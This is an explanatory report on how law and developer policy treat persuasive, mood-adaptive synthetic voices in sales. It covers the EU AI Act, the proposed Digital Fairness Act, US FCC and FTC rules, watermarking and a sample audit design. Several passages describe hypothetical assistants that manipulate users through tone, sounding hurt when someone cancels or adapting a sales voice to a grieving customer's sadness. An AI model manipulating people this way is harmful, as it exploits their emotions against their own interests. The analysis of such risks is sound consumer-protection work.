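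Two other disclosure rules in Article 50 matter for expressive voices. Anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake, such as a convincing imitation of a real person's voice, must generally disclose that the audio is artificial. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. An assistant that labels a caller as "sad" and then softens its voice would probably fall under the second rule. It is less clear whether that rule covers a model like SASLM, which adjusts its delivery to the user's raw speech without labeling an emotion. Where the rule applies, a company must disclose that the system is recognizing emotions, but not what it does with the result.

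Article 50 does not require a company to disclose that it chose a tone to persuade, or whose interest the voice serves. EU rules on political advertising go further on both points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that political advertisements must be identifiable as such and name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria they used. These rules do not govern chatbots, but the researchers think they would be a better model for persuasive AI than rules that focus on identifying machines.

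The main US federal rules on artificial voices in phone calls concern consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use such a voice, and the message must identify the business or person responsible for the call. The ruling did not require callers to disclose that the voice was synthetic, but the Commission proposed such a requirement later that year.

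California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Because the law concerns online bots and requires an intent to mislead, it would not obviously apply to an ordinary sales call by phone. Many descriptions of the law are broader. Schanke and colleagues, for example, describe it as requiring firms to disclose automated customer-service agents at the start of any interaction, with fines of up to $2,500.

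The table shows which facts each law or experiment covers.

| Law or experiment | The voice or message comes from an AI | It aims to persuade | Whose interest it serves | It adapts to mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Yes | No | No | Partly, through the rule on emotion recognition |
| EU political advertising rules | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US rules on artificial voices in calls | Not under the 2024 ruling | No | Names the caller | No |
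| California's bot law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues (voice) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schanke and colleagues (voice and text) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues (voice) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gallegos and colleagues (text) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (text) | Yes | Yes, with the exact instructions | All groups knew | No |
| Greubel and colleagues (chatbot) | Not the focus | No | Yes | No |

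The last column is nearly empty, although adaptation to mood may be what listeners are least able to notice on their own. Researchers could easily test a notice about it by showing the notice to half the users of an adaptive assistant and comparing what the two groups buy.

### What a listener can perceive

A disclosure helps listeners only if it reaches them while they are deciding. On a phone call or a smart speaker without a screen, the disclosure usually has to be audible.

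| Form of notice | What the listener perceives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One spoken notice at the start | A sentence before the conversation | She may miss or forget it |
| Repeated spoken notices | A reminder at intervals or before a purchase | It interrupts, and she may stop listening to it |
| Text on a screen | A label that can stay visible | It is useless if she isn't looking |
| Watermark in the audio | Nothing, unless a device detects it and alerts her | She depends on someone else's software |

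A single notice at the start suits a two-minute sales call. It works less well for a kitchen assistant, because someone may walk in halfway through a recommendation. Delivery also matters. A rule that required only certain words would let a company rush through the notice in a flat voice and then slow down for the offer.

Repeating the notice helps people who missed it, but a spoken reminder interrupts the conversation, whereas a reader can ignore a banner like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and still see the message. In their review of earlier work in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report that persistent disclaimers on written AI answers tend to help people rely on the answers when they should and not when they shouldn't. For speech, a single reminder just before payment might provide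 much of this benefit.

A watermark is a pattern, usually too faint to hear, that the speech generator adds to the audio so that detection software can later recognise the recording as synthetic. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and points out that a company can fully comply with Article 50(2) while the person who receives the content learns nothing from the mark. Watermarks are more useful to a platform that checks uploaded recordings or an investigator tracing a fraud. A phone could also check incoming calls and warn its owner, if the watermark survived the phone line's compression.

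A watermark identifies a voice as synthetic but does not explain why it sounds excited. A shop that uses an excited voice to recommend a kettle could offer a button that repeats the recommendation in a neutral voice. If the kettle then seemed much less appealing, the customer would have some evidence that the excited voice had influenced her. The comparison would be imperfect because the first version might still be affecting her. The shop could avoid this by playing the neutral version first and letting customers ask for the excited one.

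## Limits that developers and the law place on persuasive voices

Besides disclosing information about a voice, companies can change what customers hear. Developers can restrict which tones their systems produce or what businesses may use those tones for. Shops can change the conditions under which customers choose, for example by reading out the price in a neutral voice before payment. After release, auditors can test whether the tone affects what people buy.

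### Restricting tones and uses

Developers already restrict some kinds of synthetic speech. OpenAI let GPT-4o use only preset voices created with voice actors. A separate program checked the speech as the model generated it and stopped the output if it no longer matched the preset voice. The program caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI also instructed an early version of its voice mode not to sing, to help avoid copyright problems. A developer could try to block a pleading or panicked tone in a similar way.

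Tone is harder to recognise than a speaker's identity, though. In Zhang and colleagues' acoustic measurements, the exaggerated authoritative voice had almost the same average pitch as the normal friendly one (222 and 225 Hz) and the same speed. The two differed more in voice quality, so a rule based on pitch or speed would not distinguish them. Checking written transcripts, as OpenAI did to screen GPT-4o's speech for harmful content, would miss the tone.

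Restrictions on tone also work only while the developer controls the model. Wang and colleagues published the code for CoCoEmo, their method of steering existing speech models towards an emotion. If a developer removed the "excited" setting from a model that anyone can download, a shop with some technical skill could make the model sound excited again.

A developer could instead allow every tone but limit how businesses use it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers avoid authoritative voices wherever users should make an unbiased choice, and take extreme care with emotional or urgent voices in selling. Many systems take written style instructions, which a developer could search for lines such as "sound hurt if the user wants to cancel". A business could evade the search by asking for a "wistful" voice, or by picking a preset voice that already sounds excitable. The recommendation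 about authoritative voices relies heavily on the study's largest and least controlled comparison, so it is better as a precaution than as an established rule.

### Changing how an assistant offers a choice

Dubiel and colleagues want guidelines under which assistants present all options with "equitable vocal attributes". In practice, one voice would read every option at the same speed and with the same warmth. This would rule out the pairing of voices in their meal experiment. It would also stop companies from transferring customers who want to cancel a subscription to an agent with a less attractive voice, a trick they warn about. They suspect that a company could steer people even with a single voice by slightly degrading the audio for one option, so the rule should also cover sound quality.

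A rule that assistants must describe every product in the same tone does not protect the option of buying nothing, which assistants seldom read out. A shop could comply fully by describing all its kettles in the same excited voice. To treat buying nothing equally, the assistant would also have to say "or you can keep the kettle you have" in that voice. Even then, one tone may suit some options better than others, since excitement fits a party snack better than a salad.

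Using a neutral voice by default for purchases and cancellations avoids some of these problems, but a shop could still use an excited voice earlier in the conversation. In the German shopping experiment, the excited voice kept listeners' pulses raised throughout the shopping trip, so a neutral final question might come too late. A neutral voice can also be persuasive, as it was in the experiment with product reviews.

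Like Dubiel's team, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving users control over the voice, including a setting for emotional intensity. But if exaggerated emotion makes a voice less effective, as it seemed to in the Mandarin study, a customer who turned the intensity down a little might become easier to persuade. A switch that selects a neutral voice would be safer than an intensity slider, though many people never change a default setting.

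A pause before payment gives excitement time to fade. The assistant could stop, state the product, price and seller in a neutral voice, and wait for an answer. Dubiel and colleagues similarly suggest giving users more reason to reconsider a decision. The experiments did not measure how quickly the effect of a tone wears off, so it is unknown how long the pause should last. Shops would be tempted to use the pause for another recommendation, and customers who reorder the same soap every month would find the delay annoying.

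A limit on tuning could forbid companies to select a tone by its effect on sales, or require them to track another outcome too. If a company tracked complaints and kept the voice that produced the fewest, it might end up with one that discourages people from complaining. One of Zhang's participants said that a more enthusiastic tone made a negative review less likely, and another said the same of a sincere tone. A written survey some days later would be harder to distort, because customers would answer it without hearing the voice.

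### An audit of a sales voice

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a shop's excited voice makes people buy a special offer. An auditor recruits 3,000 adults and gives each of them 10 euros to spend or keep, as in the German experiment, at a total cost of 30,000 euros. Half hear the shop's usual excited voice, and half hear a neutral version of it say the same words. The auditor uses several products and checks that both versions are equally easy to understand.

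The auditor sets the decision rule in advance. The voice passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in purchases lies below 5 percentage points. If 40% of people buy after hearing the neutral voice, and the excited voice truly makes no difference, the audit needs about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing it:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,500

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval and 0.84 to the 80% chance. These are two possible results:

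| | Neutral voice | Excited voice | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 600 of 1,500 buy (40%) | 615 of 1,500 buy (41%) | 1.0 points | −2.5 to +4.5 | Pass |
| Result B | 600 of 1,500 buy (40%) | 648 of 1,500 buy (43.2%) | 3.2 points | −0.3 to +6.7 | No pass |

Although chance could explain the difference in result B, the voice does not pass, because the data are also compatible with an effect of 6 points. If a voice failed only when the difference was statistically significant, companies would benefit from running small audits. An audit with 100 people per group would miss a true effect of 5 points about nine times in ten.

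The 5-point limit is a policy judgement. It roughly equals the effect that persuasive human speakers had on choices in Van Zant and Berger's experiment, and a regulator might consider it too high. Lowering it to 2 points would raise the number of participants needed to about 19,000.

A voice that fails the test isn't necessarily harmful, since a livelier delivery may have helped people understand a good offer. The auditor should therefore test what listeners remember and ask them a week later whether they would buy the product again. If buyers who heard the excited voice are more likely to regret their purchase than other buyers, the regulator has a much stronger case.

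Companies could also game the audit. If a shop tested 20 voices that each truly raised purchases by 5 points, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck, so companies should have to report every attempt. A shop could also give the auditor a calmer voice than its customers hear. The auditor could detect this by comparing that voice with recordings of ordinary calls. An assistant that adapts to the user's mood has no fixed recording to test, so the auditor would have to play it the same request in a tired voice and a cheerful one and have listeners respond to both replies.

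### Developers' own policies

Developers' rules for synthetic voices have focused mainly on whose voice a system copies. ElevenLabs, which sells speech generation and voice cloning, prohibits deceptive impersonation and asks customers to verify that a voice is theirs before it makes a high-quality clone. The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI bans scams and impersonation intended to deceive. These rules don't prohibit a shop from using an excited, invented voice to sell a real product.

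OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban fraud and impersonation, and also prohibit customers from using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The wording is broad enough to cover tone, but it does not specify whether a voice tuned for sales counts as manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it monitors in its most advanced models. It is concerned with systems that could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale, far beyond what is at stake in an ordinary sale.

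Hume AI, which specialises in emotionally expressive voices, comes closest to addressing the subject directly. The Hume Initiative, a nonprofit linked to the company, has published guidelines under which AI that responds to emotional cues should serve people's well-being and not treat their emotions as a means to an end. Taken literally, this would forbid a shop from exciting customers to sell more. It would be hard to enforce, because a business can almost always claim that customers enjoy a cheerful voice.

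OpenAI's approach to emotional influence has changed since it released GPT-4o. In the model's 2024 system card, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust a model more than they should. Early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought such relationships might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact. It promised to study emotional reliance further.

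In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate GPT-4o's voice as low risk. It said it would address persuasion through other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models and estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The tests check, among other things, whether replies encourage contact with other people. A reply's words could encourage such contact while the voice speaking them made the user want to stay.

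### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a system meets several conditions, and a shopping assistant with an excited voice would probably not meet all of them.

A regulator would have to show that the system uses a subliminal technique, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. An excited voice is audible, so it is not subliminal in the way that a sound too faint to hear would be. Whether it is purposefully manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. The regulator would have a better case if the shop's records showed that it had tested many tones, kept the one that led to the most sales and ignored signs that customers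 regretted buying.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and causing them to decide differently. An audit can show that some people would have decided differently, but not that the voice made them less informed. If the lively delivery helped customers understand the offer, the voice would not meet this condition, despite its effect on sales. The Act does not specify how many decisions must change, so lawyers could argue about whether 5 customers in 100 are enough.

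Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The kettle almost certainly fails this condition, because a customer who regrets a 40-euro purchase has lost little and can often return it. An excited voice might meet the condition if it sold expensive loans to people who could not repay them. It might also do so by selling the same person unnecessary extras every month, because the Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation could protect customers in debt.

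The preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's obligations for chatbots and customer-service assistants as minimal in most cases. Ordinary sales voices therefore fall mainly under consumer law.

### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits practices that mislead consumers or put undue pressure on them, if this is likely to change a decision such as whether to buy. It does not require significant harm. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive covers conduct before, during and after a transaction. The directive could therefore apply to a voice that discourages a customer from returning a kettle. It also applies to companies outside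 the EU that sell to EU consumers.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a presentation can be misleading even if every stated fact is correct. A regulator could use this rule against a voice assistant that describes an untested kettle in the tone of a satisfied owner. But the test is whether the average consumer would be misled, and that consumer expects some enthusiasm from a seller. The directive also allows exaggerated advertising that people don't take literally.

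The Commission's proposal, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation and add rules for digital services. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the main provision, Article 10, which would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has similar wording but covers only online platforms and excludes practices that existing consumer law covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface. A voice assistant would probably count as one, since the Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software.

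The proposal would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, gives three examples: creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one. An assistant could do all three through its delivery, by sounding urgent about the remaining stock, sounding disappointed when a customer declines, and reading one option warmly while mumbling the rest. The final text and the courts will determine whether the bans cover delivery as well as wording. The Commission could add patterns without new legislation.

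The EU Digital Fairness Act would make two smaller changes that matter for expressive voices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a consumer decision, so a companion app that sounded hurt whenever someone said goodbye could break the rules without selling anything. Vulnerability could also result from a person's circumstances, not only from age or disability, which might protect a grieving customer from an assistant that adapts its sales voice to her sadness. However, according to the blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured an option with a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, and the relevant article of the Act does not include that ban.

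Dolejš reports that the proposal would require companies offering automated shopping agents to let users choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. Confirming a contract would be similar to a pause before payment. Before asking for consent, the agent would have to state basic information, including the price and the seller. These rules govern what the agent must say, so a company could still give it an excited voice.

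The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which is a short time for so much redesign, according to the blog. Dubiel and colleagues note that speech is transient, which makes it harder to regulate than a misleading button that an investigator can screenshot. Investigators would therefore need recordings of the speech.

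### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

US federal law has no general ban on manipulative AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. Customers may be unable to avoid an influence they cannot detect, but the FTC would also have to show that the injury outweighed the benefits of a clear and pleasant voice. To prove deception, it would have to show that the voice's tone was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision.

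Cancellation is easier to regulate. Companies that sell subscriptions online must provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. An assistant that sounded hurt would probably comply if it cancelled immediately, but might not if it kept pleading. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. A federal appeals court struck down a broader FTC rule on cancellation in July 2025 because of how the agency had adopted it.

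California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially undermines people's autonomy or choice, and it treats consent obtained through one as invalid. State regulations also call for symmetry between accepting and refusing, which is close to the equal treatment that Dubiel and colleagues recommend. These rules concern personal data, so they might apply to an assistant that asked for permission to record a conversation in a warm voice and offered the option to refuse in a cold one, but not to the sale of a product.

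The table applies the rules to four voices. Its entries are predictions from the wording of the rules, not rulings.

| Voice | EU ban on manipulative AI | Current EU consumer law | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | FTC powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a kettle excitedly | Very unlikely to apply | Unlikely, unless the tone misleads | Possible | Unlikely |
| Sounds hurt when a user cancels | Unlikely for a cheap subscription | Possible | More likely | Possible if it obstructs cancelling |
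| Reads sponsored products warmly and others flatly | Unlikely | Possible, especially if it hides the payment | More likely | Possible if it hides the payment |
| Sells costly loans excitedly to people in debt | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### The case for restriction and its costs

Supporters of stricter rules doubt that customers can protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the Commission's proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users (Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). This objection is strong for voice settings, because a customer is unlikely to turn off an influence she hasn't noticed. Experience may not help her much, since Zhang and colleagues report that the voices in the Mandarin study still influenced participants, even though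 they found changes of voice easier to notice as the session went on.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep people listening. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that chatbots use emotional tricks to keep users engaged, and that existing rules have not stopped this because enforcement is too complicated and slow. A clear ban on certain tones would be quicker to enforce than a general standard that requires proof of manipulation in each case. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. A voice that makes it emotionally difficult to end a conversation might count as addictive design.

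But broad limits would also affect people who depend on synthetic speech. Someone who cannot speak may use a speech device to joke, complain and comfort a child, and a flat voice would make it harder for her to express herself. If she ran a shop, she would have as much reason as any other shopkeeper to sound enthusiastic about her products, but a rule against expressive synthetic voices in selling would prevent her from doing so because of her disability.

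Adewale and colleagues designed EmoSay partly for reading support, language learning and therapeutic simulations. They cite research suggesting that expressive speech can hold learners' attention and improve comprehension, and that it can convey nuance and urgency to people who use screen readers. Zhang and colleagues also see a use for confident voices in emergency alerts and empathetic ones in conversations with patients.

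EmoSay's own evaluation is weak evidence for these benefits. Its 30 participants, most aged 25 to 34, rated the system after trying it, and no comparison group used a neutral voice. Of the factors tested, how natural the voice sounded best predicted satisfaction. The study therefore does not show how much an emotional tone helps with learning or with using a screen reader, which a regulator would need to know to estimate what users would lose under a ban.

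A ban would also require an official definition of "neutral". Some of Zhang's participants found neutral voices rigid, while others trusted them more because they sounded objective. The researchers also warn that people from different cultures perceive emotional speech differently. A regulator that prescribed one style could favour listeners used to it and make the assistant seem cold to others.

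A narrower rule could require a company's assistant to use the same tone for every option, but only when the company earns money from the user's decision, and only while the assistant is presenting the options, asking for payment or handling a cancellation. This would cost companies little and would not require proof that tone has a large effect. An audiobook app could still read a child's story expressively, but it would have to use the same tone when asking the parent to buy the next story as when offering to stop.
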